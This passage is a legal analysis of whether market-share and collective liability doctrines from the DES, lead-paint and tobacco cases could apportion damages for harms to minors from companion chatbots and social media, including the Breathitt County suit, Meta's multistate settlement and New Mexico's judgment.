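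Justice Richardson, dissenting, objected that a company would have to pay a plaintiff even when it had very probably not injured her. He also complained that nobody could tell what a "substantial" share was, and that these plaintiffs could choose whom to sue, while a plaintiff who knows who injured her can sue only that company. Five years later, the Supreme Court of California decided that a company's 10% share of national DES sales was not substantial.

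### How different states divide the bill

*Sindell* left open who bears the loss when some producers are missing. In *Brown v. Superior Court* (1988), the Supreme Court of California chose several liability, under which each company pays only its own share. If the companies in court sold 60% of the DES, a woman who lost $100,000 receives $60,000. Joint and several liability could have made a company with 1% of the market pay the whole judgment, so its payment would no longer have matched the harm it did. The judges refused to scale the defendants' shares up to 100% for the same reason. Several liability also leaves the plaintiff to bear an insolvent company's share of the loss.

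*Brown* also prevents plaintiffs from using market share to prove fraud, because fraud depends on what a particular company knew. Parents in California who accuse a chatbot maker of lying about its product's safety would have to prove which maker lied to them.

Nearly 500 DES cases were pending in New York when its highest court, the Court of Appeals, chose a rule in *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly & Co* (1989). The judges used each company's share of the national market, because Californians had spent years trying to measure smaller markets and had ended up with national figures. They also made companies that had sold DES for use in pregnancy pay even if they could prove that their pills had not injured the plaintiff. In their view, a company owed damages for the risk it had created for the public, and should not escape liability because its pills happened to have a recognizable shape. They admitted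 that, under this rule, a company's liability in a given case did not depend on whether it had caused the injury. Judge Mollen would have excused companies that could prove they had not caused the injury and made the rest jointly and severally liable.

In *Collins v. Eli Lilly* (1984), Wisconsin's highest court decided that market shares would be too hard to prove. Under its "risk contribution" rule, a jury divides the damages according to how much each company contributed to the risk. Jurors may consider market share, but also whether a company tested the drug, warned of its dangers or kept selling it after it should have known about them. The plaintiff can sue just one company and recover all her damages from it, unless that company proves that its DES could not have reached her mother. The New York judges called this the "most refined approach", but did not want juries in hundreds of cases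 to each assess scores of companies.

Washington State's highest court chose another rule in 1984. Courts presume that the defendants had equal market shares, then let each one prove that its real share was smaller. If four companies start at 25% and one proves that it sold only 5%, the other three each pay about 31.7% of the damages.

| State | How judges or juries divide the damages | Does a company escape if it proves it did not make the pills? | Does the plaintiff recover everything? |
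|---|---|---|---|
| California | By share of the relevant market | Yes | Only if all producers are in court |
| New York | By share of the national market | No | Only if all producers are in court |
| Wisconsin | By contribution to the risk | Yes | Yes, even from one company |
| Washington | Equally, unless a company proves a smaller share | Yes | Usually |

### Lead paint, guns and gasoline

Few courts have used market-share liability for anything but DES. Rostron's *Beyond Market Share Liability* reports that five states had clearly followed California by 2004, while the highest courts of five others had indicated they would not apply the theory to any product. It found only a handful of reported cases about other products: mineral spirits, a gasoline additive, a childhood vaccine, blood-clotting proteins and asbestos brake pads. Courts usually refuse to apply the theory because the product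 is not "fungible", meaning one company's version is not interchangeable with another's.

Lead paint failed this test in most states. Pennsylvania's highest court rejected market-share liability for it in 1997, because paints contained different amounts of lead in forms that the body absorbs differently.

Wisconsin is the exception. In *Thomas v. Mallett* (2005), a majority of its Supreme Court let Steven Thomas use risk contribution against companies that had made lead pigment or taken over firms that did, even though the companies argued that their pigments varied too much for the DES rule to apply. Thomas had lived in two old Milwaukee rental houses and, according to the Federalist Society, had received about $325,000 from the landlords' insurers before he sued the companies. A dissenting justice warned that companies might have to pay for injuries they "did not and could not have caused",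 and noted that no other state had applied collective liability to lead paint on similar facts.

About 170 lawsuits used the theory. Three test cases went to trial in 2019 and produced a $6 million judgment against three companies, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner's *Seventh Circuit Confronts Wisconsin’s “Risk-Contribution” Theory* (2021). A federal appeals court reversed that judgment in April 2021, sixteen years after *Thomas*. It ruled for one company and ordered a new trial for the other two.

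The gun cases are closer to the chatbot problem. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), relatives of people killed with handguns argued that manufacturers had negligently let guns reach the illegal market. New York's highest court, which had adopted the broad rule in *Hymowitz*, refused to extend it to guns. Police can often identify the gun that injured someone, and the manufacturers had sold their guns in different ways, which created different risks. Both points apply to chatbots. Account records can show which product someone used, and companies design and market their products differently.

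In 2001 a federal court in New York went the other way, allowing market-share claims against oil companies over MTBE, a gasoline additive that had leaked into groundwater. Gasoline contained 2% to 15% MTBE, so a gallon from one company could be far more dangerous than a gallon from another. But each unit of MTBE carried the same risk, so the court could divide liability on that basis. Rostron points out that other courts have refused to make this adjustment for benzene in gasoline or for allergy-causing proteins in latex gloves, and that no clear rule explains the difference.

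A plaintiff suing chatbot companies would want to copy the MTBE argument by identifying the harmful ingredient and dividing liability by how much of it each company supplied. Flattery is the obvious candidate, but nobody has a way to measure it in units that carry the same risk in every product. A flattering reply about a poem is presumably less harmful than one about a quarrel with a friend.

### Do chatbots meet the conditions?

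The DES cases had several features that made market-share liability reasonable. Companion chatbots share only some of them.

| Condition | DES | Companion chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| The plaintiff cannot find out whose product she used | Usually met | Rarely met |
| Every unit of the product carries the same risk | Met, per milligram | Not met |
| One company's product did the injury | Usually met | Often not met |
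| The type of product injured this plaintiff | Good evidence in many cases | Not yet shown |
| Companies with a substantial market share are in court | Difficult | Fairly easy |
| The injury appears long after the exposure | Met | Probably met |

Account records, phone data and a child's own memory will usually identify the chatbots she used. K.G.M. could name all four platforms she sued, but had difficulty proving what they had done to her. Identification will be harder for children who used a shared school login or a small app that has since shut down and whose records are gone. Even then, the uncertainty may concern only one of the products they used.

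Market-share liability might suit the unusual case in which several sellers offer the same product and the injured person cannot tell whose they used. *Write This Down* (Page, 2019) suggests it for injuries from products that different sellers 3D-print from identical blueprints. Similarly, a dozen small apps might run the same freely downloadable model with the same romantic character and require no account. A boy who had used one of them and could not remember which would be in much the same position as Judith Sindell.

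The original doctrine also requires proof that the type of product injured the plaintiff. DES plaintiffs with the rare cancer had strong evidence of this. The 14-year-old in the earlier example lacks such evidence, because there is only a one-in-three chance that chatbots of any kind caused her difficulties. Dividing that third among three companies would not prove that chatbots caused them. Rostron accepts this limit and says that perhaps no method of allocation can help a plaintiff whose uncertainty extends beyond which defendant harmed her.

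The biggest mismatch is that children often use several chatbots, and more than one may have contributed to the harm. In *Summers*, only one hunter hit the plaintiff. A girl who used products A and C for two years is more like a homeowner whose house burned down after two fires merged. She knows who made both products and needs a court to divide the damages fairly.

### Versions that fit chatbots better

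In *The Doctrinal Unity of Alternative Liability and Market-Share Liability*, Geistfeld offers a theory that covers both the hunters and the fires, in which the plaintiff proves causation against the defendants as a group. Many scholars instead think *Sindell* makes companies pay for creating a risk, whether or not they caused the injury.

Geistfeld begins by adding a third hunter to *Summers*. Each man could then show a two-thirds probability that one of the others had fired the shot. If that were a defense, all three would go free, although one of them shot the plaintiff. Courts already reject a similar defense when two carelessly set fires merge and either would have burned the house down. Neither fire is a but-for cause, but a defendant cannot escape liability by pointing to the other person's negligence. Geistfeld concludes that when each defendant may have wrongfully caused the harm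 and at least one of them did, none can use the others' wrongdoing as a defense that would clear them all.

He applies this to six DES companies that each had 10% of the market. Any one company is unlikely to have made the plaintiff's pills, but the probability that one of the six did is 60%, so she has met the ordinary standard of proof against the group. Each company is responsible only for the risk it contributed, so each pays 10% of her damages and she receives 60% in total. On this view, a "substantial" share has to mean more than half of the market.

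The New York and Wisconsin rules do not fit this theory. A company that sold DES only in California cannot have injured a woman who was exposed in New York, so it does not belong in the group. Wisconsin's rule can make a single company pay all of the damages, which is more than its contribution.

Geistfeld's theory would help a child who used several badly designed chatbots whose effects overlapped, as California's rule on overlapping causes already does. But she would still have to show that the products together probably caused the harm, and a relative risk of 1.5 would not be enough. A company with a reasonably safe design would not belong in the group of defendants, because it did nothing wrong.

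Rostron argues that when products are not equally dangerous, a court should adjust the market shares for risk instead of awarding the plaintiff nothing. He had represented plaintiffs or their supporters in some of the gun cases, so he was not neutral, but his analysis of "fungible" is persuasive. Courts use the word for products that do the same job, look the same, or are equally dangerous, but only equal danger matters for dividing damages by sales. DES pills came in many shapes and colors, yet nobody thought a pill's color should affect its maker's share of the damages.

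He suggests that a court could do this using product tests for vaccines and experts' estimates of relative danger for asbestos brake pads. For guns, it could look at injuries that investigators have traced to a manufacturer and assume that the untraced injuries follow the same pattern.

All of these methods have counterparts for chatbots. Researchers could send the same simulated quarrels to each chatbot and count how often it encourages the user to apologize, although this would measure the chatbot's behavior and not its effect on children. They could also study children who used only one product and use the results to divide responsibility among products for children who used several. The phone study in which the average user typed into only 1.29 apps suggests that many people use a single product, at least by that measure. But researchers would again have to adjust for differences between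 the children who choose each product.

Once a court has estimates of relative risk, it can use a child's own records in place of market shares. Suppose a girl spent 300 hours on A and 75 on C, and has proved $100,000 in damages. An hour on C is four times as risky as an hour on A, so both companies get the same weight (300 × 1 and 75 × 4) and each pays $50,000. Dividing by her hours alone would charge A's company $80,000. Dividing by the two products' shares of all minors' minutes (60% and 10%) would charge it about $86,000, based mainly on what other children did. If each product made the other more harmful, this calculation would not be enough, and the court could average over the orders in which the products could be removed, as in the chatbot and social media example.

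The American Law Institute publishes the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of the law. Rostron reports that its drafters saw the appeal of adjusting shares for risk but strongly doubted that courts could do it. Other critics find the adjustment too speculative. Rostron answers that imprecise shares can still be fair, and the majority in *Sindell* similarly noted that juries routinely divide fault without exact figures. The jury in K.G.M.'s case split responsibility 70/30 without having to use a formula. A formula with uncertain risk estimates would at least let the companies see the assumptions and challenge them.

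Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, argues that market-share liability suits AI even without such changes, because a few very large companies dominate the industry, their algorithms are similar, and some of the harm will take years to appear. Her point about concentration is sound, since a plaintiff could bring most of the chatbot market into court by suing a handful of companies. Similar algorithms are a weaker reason, because the same model can play a strict tutor in one app and an adoring boyfriend in another. Lior also hopes that the threat of market-share liability would encourage companies to track their products, and if it did, fewer plaintiffs would need that form of liability.

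In *Untangling AI Liability*, Abraham and Sharkey expect conventional tort principles to resolve many AI cases with little or no change. For example, a jury can judge whether a chatbot's design was defective without knowing how the model arrived at a particular answer. They also argue that different uses of AI need different liability rules. Under that approach, a state could divide liability by market share only for untraceable apps and apply ordinary rules to products with good records.

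### What to count

A court that divides liability by market share must choose how to measure each share. The drug cases left this choice fairly open. In 1987, Washington's highest court decided that judges could compare the number of pills, the milligrams of DES, the revenue, or anything else for which reliable figures existed.

Suppose the 4,000 cases in the hypothetical state cost $40 million in extra counseling and teaching, or $10,000 each, and the three companies together owe all of it. As before, A has 60% of minors' minutes, B has 30% and C has 10%. Suppose also that A earns 80% of the industry's revenue, B earns 5% and C earns 15%. In the state, 70,000 minors use A at least occasionally, 40,000 use B and 15,000 use C, with some minors counted more than once.

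| Measure of share | A pays | B pays | C pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $32.0 million | $2.0 million | $6.0 million |
| Number of minors using the product | $22.4 million | $12.8 million | $4.8 million |
| Minors' minutes | $24 million | $12 million | $4 million |
| Minors' minutes weighted by risk | $15 million | $15 million | $10 million |

Revenue is the easiest figure to get from company accounts, but it measures harm poorly. A's revenue might come mostly from adults who pay for help at work, while children use free versions that earn almost nothing. New York's judges excluded companies that had not sold DES for use in pregnancy, and a court could similarly exclude adults' use of chatbots from the calculation.

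Counting users removes the adults, but a boy who tried C once counts as much as a girl who talks to it every night. Counting minutes fixes that problem and is probably the best measure companies could supply today. But it assumes every minute is equally harmful, so C's company pays $4 million even though its product caused $10 million of the damage.

Weighting by risk is right in principle because it bases each company's share on the harm its product did, but the shares are only as accurate as the risk estimates. Under the alternative estimates considered earlier, C's company would owe $5.7 million if a minute on C is twice as risky as a minute on A, and $13.3 million if it is six times as risky. If liability is divided by minutes alone, the company owes $4 million whatever the risk estimate.

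A court could combine the two measures by adapting Washington's rule. It would presume that every minute is equally risky and let any party prove otherwise. A's company could save up to $9 million by showing that its product is safer than its rivals'. C's company would have no reason to volunteer its research, so the plaintiff would need a way to obtain it.

A court should use companies' market shares from the years when the children were exposed, because chatbot companies come and go quickly. A company with 10% of the market today may have had half of it when the children were nine. DES companies also kept entering and leaving the market over 24 years, which was one reason Wisconsin's judges thought market shares would be nearly impossible to calculate. Market share can also be used to reduce what a single defendant owes for harm that other companies helped to cause, an issue that arose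 in New Mexico's case against Meta.

### Objections

Many judges still agree with Richardson that liability should require proof that the defendant injured the plaintiff. Geistfeld counts on the wide acceptance of *Summers* to persuade them, but a court can accept *Summers* and still refuse to go further, because both possible culprits in that case were in court and each was as likely as not to have fired the shot. The objection has more force for chatbots than for DES, because one can usually find out which products a child used. Under New York's rule, C's company would pay a girl who had used only A. The judges in *Hymowitz* accepted such a result only for plaintiffs who could not possibly identify the manufacturer.

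A simple market-share rule also gives companies too little reason to make their products safer. Suppose C's company halves C's risk per minute and children's use stays the same. C then causes 500 cases instead of 1,000, and the total cost falls from $40 million to $35 million. If shares are weighted by risk, C's company saves the whole $5 million. If shares are based on minutes alone, it pays 10% of $35 million, or $3.5 million, and saves only $500,000. A's company saves $3 million and B's saves $1.5 million, though neither made its product safer.

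Sheiner thought that shared liability could help because it gives companies a reason to work together on safety. A's company would gain $3 million if C improved, so it might help pay for the improvement or support a common system for reporting harm. This is more likely with three companies than with 300. But C's company would be taking money and advice from competitors, and it might prefer to keep a design that children find hard to put down.

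Some judges also think legislatures, not courts, should make a change this large. Iowa's highest court gave that reason for refusing to adopt market-share liability for DES plaintiffs in 1986. Page proposes a model statute for this reason, and also because federal judges applying state law have been unwilling to assume that a state accepts market-share liability when its courts have not said so.

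## Claims by states and school districts

A state or school district can avoid much of the trouble that individual plaintiffs face because it sues over the public's losses or its own. In the hypothetical state, each of the 12,000 struggling heavy users would probably lose an individual suit. But if the 4,000 of them whom the chatbots pushed below the cut-off cost the state $40 million in extra counseling and teaching, the state has lost that amount even if it can't identify those children.

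The plaintiff would still have to prove that chatbots can cause such difficulties, and it would need a defensible estimate of the 4,000. It would usually also have to show that the companies did something wrong. How much of this a court demands depends on the kind of claim.

### Public nuisance

A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right the public shares, such as public health. The usual remedy is abatement, in which a court orders the defendant to end the nuisance and its continuing effects, or to pay for measures that will. A government suing over a product has to prove that a widespread harm exists and that the company's conduct was a substantial factor in it, but it doesn't have to trace any one person's injury to that conduct.

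Ten California cities and counties used this theory against companies that had sold lead paint in *People v. ConAgra* (2017). Nobody could identify whose paint was on which wall, and the courts did not require the plaintiffs to do so. It was enough that ConAgra, NL Industries and Sherwin-Williams, or firms they had taken over, had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing that it endangered children. The trial judge made the three companies jointly and severally liable for a $1.15 billion fund to inspect houses and remove the hazard. An appeal court upheld liability only for houses built before 1951, because it found too little evidence of such promotion in later years, and the trial court then cut the fund to $409 million. In 2019 the companies settled for $305 million, split equally, although they probably had not caused equal shares of the harm.

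A state that sued a chatbot company for promoting companionship to minors while knowing of the danger would need evidence of both the promotion and the knowledge. Internal safety tests could show that the company knew, but its knowledge would be harder to prove if it had never run any.

In *State ex rel. Hunter v. Johnson & Johnson* (2021), the Oklahoma Supreme Court held by five votes to one that nuisance law does not cover making, marketing and selling lawful products. It reversed an order for the company to pay $465 million, the estimated cost of one year of the state's plan to deal with opioid addiction. The majority reasoned that such sales seldom violate a right the public shares, that a manufacturer cannot control its product after selling it, and that liability might never end. They also objected that Johnson & Johnson had supplied only about 3% of the opioids prescribed in the state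 but would have had to pay for the harm done by all of them.

The argument about control would not help a chatbot company much, since the company runs the product on its own servers and can change it overnight. The first argument would be more useful, because the company could say that poor social skills in 4,000 children are private misfortunes rather than an injury to a public right. Better evidence could answer only the 3% objection. If the hypothetical state could show that product C causes a quarter of the cases, a court could charge C's company for a quarter of the abatement.

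### Penalties counted by violation

Consumer protection laws let a state seek a fixed penalty for each unfair or deceptive act. In California the maximum under the main statute is $2,500 per violation, and the state does not have to prove that anyone was hurt. The total depends mostly on what counts as one violation. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a case about pelvic mesh implants, the courts counted brochures, advertisements and other misleading communications. An appeal court upheld $302 million, at $1,250 for each of about 241,600 violations. It struck out roughly $42 million for sales conversations because the state had not shown what the representatives said in them.

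Suppose A's company told the public 20 times that its chatbot was safe for children, knowing this was doubtful. The hypothetical state has the same $2,500 maximum, and 70,000 of its minors use A.

| What counts as one violation | Violations | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Each public statement | 20 | $50,000 |
| Each minor who used the product | 70,000 | $175 million |
| Each day that each minor used it, at 100 days each | 7 million | $17.5 billion |

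In the earlier example, A caused $15 million of the state's costs. The penalty could be a three-hundredth of that amount or more than a thousand times that amount, even if the evidence about children stayed the same. Judges can set a penalty below the maximum, and California's statute requires them to consider the company's assets as well as the seriousness of its conduct.

Kentucky told the federal judge overseeing its suit against Meta that it wanted $40 billion in civil penalties, according to Bloomberg Government's *Social Media Giants to Pay $27 Million in School Suit Accord* (2026). At the state's usual maximum of $2,000 per violation, that would require 20 million violations, more than four times the state's population of about 4.5 million. New Mexico won penalties against Meta in 2026.

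A state that sues for deception may still have to prove something about causation. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Defendant’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) concerns 29 states' claims against Meta. The states had collected more than a hundred statements they considered deceptive. In one, the head of Instagram told Congress in 2021 that he did not believe research suggested its products were addictive. Meta argued that such denials could not be false because the diagnostic manuals do not list social media addiction. Judge Gonzalez Rogers answered that a jury could take the denials in their ordinary sense and find them untrue if Meta had designed its platforms in ways that make teenagers use them compulsively and to their detriment.

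To win on those statements, the states would have had to show that the platforms have this effect on teenagers in general, but would not have had to show it for any particular teenager. Another of their claims rested on a federal law that, in certain circumstances, forbids companies to collect data from children under 13 without parental consent. A company that breaks this law is liable even if no child is harmed. The judge found that Meta had not met the law's notice and consent requirements, but she did not decide whether they applied to Meta.

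### Recovering public costs

A government can also sue to recover what a harm has cost it. For decades cigarette companies had defeated smokers in court, often by arguing that the smokers had chosen to take the risk. In 1994 Mississippi sued the companies for what it had spent on treating smokers through Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes, and other states followed. The states had not taken that risk themselves, and they could estimate their costs from attributable fractions instead of going through individual patients' records.

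In November 1998, 46 states signed the Master Settlement Agreement with the four largest cigarette companies. The other four states settled separately. The companies promised to pay about $206 billion over 25 years and to make further payments after that. They divided an initial $2.4 billion by stock market value, so R.J. Reynolds paid less than 7% of it, although it sold about a quarter of the country's cigarettes. The companies divide the annual payments according to each company's share of the previous year's cigarette shipments.

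The annual tobacco settlement payments resemble market-share liability, but they are based on current sales rather than sales from the years that caused the harm. Lung cancer usually appears decades after a person starts smoking, so the patients whose bills the states were recovering had mostly smoked cigarettes sold long before 1998. A company that dominated the market in 1960 and has since shrunk pays far less than one that grew later. The payments work more like a tax on current sales, and the companies raised their prices to cover them.

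Companies that stayed out of the agreement could undercut those that had signed, so the agreement also let signatories reduce their payments if they lost too much of the market to outsiders. A state could avoid the reduction by passing and enforcing a law that made outsiders put a sum into escrow for every cigarette they sold.

### British Columbia's statute

British Columbia's Tobacco Damages and Health Care Costs Recovery Act (2000) lets the province sue for the cost of treating a whole population without naming individual patients or proving what made any of them ill. Courts may rely on statistics and epidemiological studies to decide causation and damages. The Supreme Court of Canada upheld the act in 2005, and the other provinces passed similar ones.

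The province has to prove three things:

- A company breached a duty it owed to people who might be exposed to its product.
- That type of product can cause or contribute to disease.
- The company's product was on sale in the province during the breach.

The court must then presume that people would not have been exposed without the breach, and that the exposure made some of them ill. The court calculates the total cost, and each company pays a portion equal to its market share unless it proves that it contributed less. Companies that acted together can be jointly and severally liable.

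If the hypothetical state had such a law for chatbots, the presumption could matter even more than the market-share formula. In the earlier example, a safer design would have prevented only 2,400 of the 4,000 cases, and a plaintiff would ordinarily have to prove that number. Under British Columbia's approach, the companies would start out liable for all 4,000 cases and would have to prove that 1,600 would have happened anyway.

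But the act does not presume general causation, and the evidence about chatbots is weakest on that point. The act suited tobacco because scientists had settled that question long before. The market-share formula is also untested, because no province's case reached judgment before the three main companies sought protection from their creditors in 2019. In 2025 an Ontario court approved a plan for the companies to pay C$32.5 billion, most of it to the provinces and territories, from cash they held and a share of their future profits.

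British Columbia extended the model from tobacco to opioids in a 2018 act, and in March 2024 it introduced Bill 12, the Public Health Accountability and Cost Recovery Act, to extend it further. The bill would have let the province recover health costs from companies whose products or services harmed the public, and Premier David Eby presented social media as one of its targets. Business groups objected that the wording could cover almost any company. In April the government put the bill on hold after Meta, TikTok, Snap and X agreed to work with it on online safety. The bill lapsed when the legislature dissolved for that October's election, so the province never used the model against an online platform.

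An American state that copied the act might face a constitutional challenge. Florida passed a similar law for its tobacco suit in 1994. Two years later its supreme court accepted statistical evidence and market-share liability, but ruled that the state had to identify the individual patients so that the companies could contest the payments.

### The Breathitt County case

Without a statute of that kind, school districts have to rely on ordinary tort law. Breathitt County, a rural Kentucky district with fewer than 2,000 pupils, sued Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube for negligence and public nuisance. It argued that the companies had designed their platforms to make pupils use them compulsively, leaving the district to pay for the consequences.

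*Order Denying Motion for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) lists the losses the school district claimed. The district said it had spent $62,330 on phone holders, monitoring software and educational programs, and $2,183 on repairing damage connected with a TikTok challenge. By far the largest loss was the time of teachers and other staff, which its expert valued at $2.2 million to $3.0 million. Much of that figure came from a survey asking teachers how many minutes social media took from teaching on a typical day in various years back to 2014, which few people could remember accurately. The district also wanted more than $60 million for a 15-year plan of mental health services and other measures.

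On February 9, 2026, Gonzalez Rogers refused to end the case before trial. Kentucky uses the substantial factor test and lets a jury infer causation from circumstantial evidence, so the district did not have to prove that social media was the only cause, or even the main one. The companies objected that most of the district's evidence was about smartphones or "social media" in general. The judge agreed that the district needed evidence against each company but thought it had enough. The district had experts and internal documents suggesting that each platform's design encouraged compulsive use. It also had testimony that its pupils used all five platforms, and an expert's opinion that these were the ones teenagers used most (Meta owns two of them).

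She also saw no good authority for making the district divide the blame among the companies, a task she called the "quintessential role of the jury". The companies had cited a case about a woman who was exposed to fragrances more than 16,000 times and could not identify most of the products. Breathitt's pupils, by contrast, used identifiable platforms. Calvert (2026), in *Public Schools and Social Media Addiction*, rightly warned that jurors would still find it hard to divide the blame.

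An epidemiologist would find this reasoning weak. Popularity is evidence of exposure but not of risk, so a harmless app that every pupil used would pass the second and third parts of the judge's test. The test could also miss a dangerous product with few users, such as C in the hypothetical state. At this stage, though, the judge had to draw every reasonable inference in the district's favor, and she was deciding only whether a jury could find for it.

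Separating the platforms' design from other people's posts was harder. Gonzalez Rogers had ruled earlier that Section 230 and the First Amendment barred claims about endless feeds, recommendation algorithms and the timing of notifications. The districts could still sue over weak age checks and parental controls, the lack of effective tools for limiting one's own time, and obstacles to deleting an account. They could not base claims on some of the features that seem most likely to keep a child scrolling. The jurors in K.G.M.'s state-court trial, by contrast, could blame infinite scroll and autoplay.

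The companies argued that Breathitt had not separated the harm done by the permitted features from the harm done by everything else. Gonzalez Rogers answered that it did not have to, because the permitted features needed only to be a substantial factor in the pupils' compulsive use. The damages estimate did not have to split the costs between the permitted and protected features either. She could limit evidence about the protected features at trial if it threatened to mislead the jury.

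Her reasoning works best for age checks. In a 2021 survey, 19.2% of Breathitt's sixth graders said they looked at social media every couple of minutes. Most sixth graders are 11 or 12, below the platforms' minimum age of 13. If effective checks had kept those children off the platforms, they would have avoided the effects of both the posts and the feed, and nobody would need to separate the two. The reasoning is weaker for account deletion, because obstacles to deleting an account affect only pupils who try to delete one.

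The district lost on one point that matters for other nuisance suits. It had asked the jury to award the cost of its 15-year plan as damages, and asked the judge to make the companies pay, as abatement, any part the jury refused. The judge ruled that a plaintiff in federal court cannot have two chances at the same money. The district could still seek an order making the companies change their conduct.

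The companies settled in May, so no jury decided any of this. Their payments became public under Kentucky's open records law. Bloomberg Government reports that Meta paid $9 million, Snap and TikTok $8 million each, and YouTube slightly more than $2 million plus training for teachers. The total of about $27 million was a little more than the district's annual budget. More than 1,300 other districts have filed similar suits, and the next trial, involving a district in Tucson, Arizona, is due in February 2027.

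### The multistate settlement with Meta

California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey took their case against Meta to a jury trial in Oakland in August 2026, seeking roughly $200 billion in penalties and changes to Facebook and Instagram (Calvert, 2026, *Unpacking Meta’s Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General Over Alleged Harms*). On August 26, in the trial's second week, Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories for up to $17.1 billion. It denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*). Judge Gonzalez Rogers approved the deal the same day (Law360, *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*).

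Texas made its own deal for about $1 billion, which is why some reports give a total of $18 billion. Florida, which is still litigating, and New Mexico, which was pursuing its own case, also stayed out of the settlement. The settlement leaves school districts and individuals free to sue, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use*.

Meta is guaranteed to pay only about $12 billion of the money. Fortune (2026) found that California's announcement put the guaranteed amount at $12.7 billion and the District of Columbia's put it at $12.1 billion. Some of the money settles claims outside the Oakland lawsuit. Insurance Journal's *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $18 Billion Over Social Media Claims* (2026) puts the maximum for that lawsuit at $16.7 billion, and most of the states also settled older privacy claims.

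The remaining $5 billion or so depends on Meta's rivals. According to Meta (2026), YouTube and TikTok must each adopt a one-hour daily limit for teenagers, a block on use at night and better age checks. They must also each pay a sum matching the amount Meta is holding back. Half of that amount depends on YouTube's payment and half on TikTok's. Bansal and Hendrix also list Snap among the companies that would have to accept equivalent rules. A rival could become bound through a settlement, verified voluntary compliance, or a new law imposing the same rules.

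Meta also agreed to change its products for users under 18 in the participating states:

- A limit of two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram, which a teenager can lift only with a parent's permission.
- A block on most features from midnight to 6 a.m., and muted notifications during school hours.
- The option of a feed that recommendation algorithms do not personalize.
- Hidden counts of likes, and a ban on filters that imitate cosmetic surgery or extreme makeup.
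- Stronger checks to find children under 13 and teenagers who claim to be adults.

Private messages are exempt from the time limits. If the rivals join, Meta's limit falls to one hour per app and the nighttime block runs from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. Infinite scroll remains, as the privacy researcher Jennifer King pointed out to Bansal and Hendrix. Most of the terms last ten years, and an independent auditor will check Meta's compliance.

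Meta says it involved its rivals because teenagers who meet a restriction on one app move to another. This is the same substitution that could make removing product A increase the total harm in the hypothetical state. The incentive that Meta's settlement gives the states is more troubling. Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, describes it as a bounty for imposing rules on a company's competitors and says she has found no precedent. The tobacco agreement came fairly close, since it also gave states a financial reason to burden companies that had not signed, but its escrow laws dealt with money, not product design. TikTok has since made a similar bargain, settling with Alabama in September for $116.2 million, plus $183.8 million if enough other states settle with it. Keller considers TikTok's promises to change its app weaker than Meta's.

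### Why the sums say little about causation

The district's own evidence hardly supports treating these payments as estimates of the harm each company caused. Meta paid a third of the Breathitt money and YouTube about 8%, but one witness testified that the biggest challenge for the district's teachers was keeping children off YouTube, and another that Snapchat was the platform staff saw most. The Los Angeles jury had assigned YouTube 30% of the responsibility in a different plaintiff's case.

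The total does not measure Breathitt's losses either. It is roughly nine to twelve times what the district said it had already lost, and less than half of what it wanted for its plan. The companies were also paying to avoid the first trial of a school district's claims, with more than 1,300 other districts waiting. Bloomberg Intelligence had estimated that the whole litigation could cost them as much as $400 billion. With that much at risk, a company might sensibly pay a small district more than the district had lost.

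A company settles mainly to avoid the risk of losing more in court. A company with a 6% chance of losing a $200 billion claim faces an expected loss of $12 billion, even if it is certain that its product has harmed nobody. A company that caused enormous harm but has a strong defense under Section 230 might settle for very little. The amount also depends on legal costs, publicity, what the company can afford and how badly each side wants to avoid an appeal. In Meta's case, it also depended on penalties, which are based on the number of violations rather than the number of injured children, and on data collection that need not have harmed anyone.

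Meta will owe about $12 billion or about $17 billion for the same past conduct, depending on what YouTube and TikTok decide to do. The difference between these amounts cannot reflect the harm Instagram did to teenagers before 2026, because that harm does not change if TikTok later signs an agreement.

Researchers could learn more from the product changes than from the money. Meta has promised the changes only in the states that joined the deal, which include Georgia but not Florida. If Meta does not extend them to Florida, researchers could compare how teenagers' sleep, mood and friendships change in the two states. They would need measurements from before the new limits take effect. The comparison would measure only the effect of those limits, not the effect of Instagram itself, because teenagers in both states will still have Instagram.

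## The New Mexico judgment against Meta

New Mexico did not join the multistate settlement. In its own case, a judge started from a statewide harm and tried to work out what one company owed for it, which the settlements had avoided. The state sued Meta in December 2023 for deception and public nuisance, and the court tried the two claims separately. On August 6, 2026, Chief Judge Bryan Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay $567 million to abate the public nuisance. He gave his reasons in the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026).

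### The jury's $375 million penalty

A Santa Fe jury heard the deception claim first. On March 24, 2026, it found 75,000 violations of the state's Unfair Practices Act and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, or $375 million. Jurors were instructed to count the people under 18 in New Mexico who used a platform because they were not properly informed of its risks, or who would not have used it if they had been. The count is therefore of misled users and could include some whom Instagram never harmed.

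The state had sought about $2 billion, according to *Meta Jurors Weigh $2 Billion Fine in New Mexico Kid Safety Trial* (Poritz, 2026). That would have required 400,000 violations at $5,000 each. Meta's data showed an average of about 180,000 monthly Instagram users aged 13 to 17 in the state between 2018 and 2024. Meta's lawyer complained that the state had called no damages expert to explain the amount it sought.

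Biedscheid later treated the verdict as evidence that Meta's conduct was unreasonable, which the nuisance claim required. But he had kept most of the evidence about statewide harm from the jury to avoid confusing it. He decided the question of statewide harm himself after a second, non-jury trial from May 4 to May 22.

### Ward's estimate of the harm

The state first showed that young people's mental health had worsened. Dylan Pell, an epidemiologist at its health department, testified that persistent sadness or hopelessness among high school students was 16% higher in 2023 than in 2013. Major depressive episodes among the young had more than doubled over about the same period. Because other things also changed in those years, such trends can't show how much of the decline social media caused. The state relied on Zachary Ward, an expert in computational decision science and health science,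 to estimate that share. Ward testified that it can be statistically isolated and quantified (Salvatore, 2026, *Social Media Harm To Teens Can Be Pinpointed, Judge Told*).

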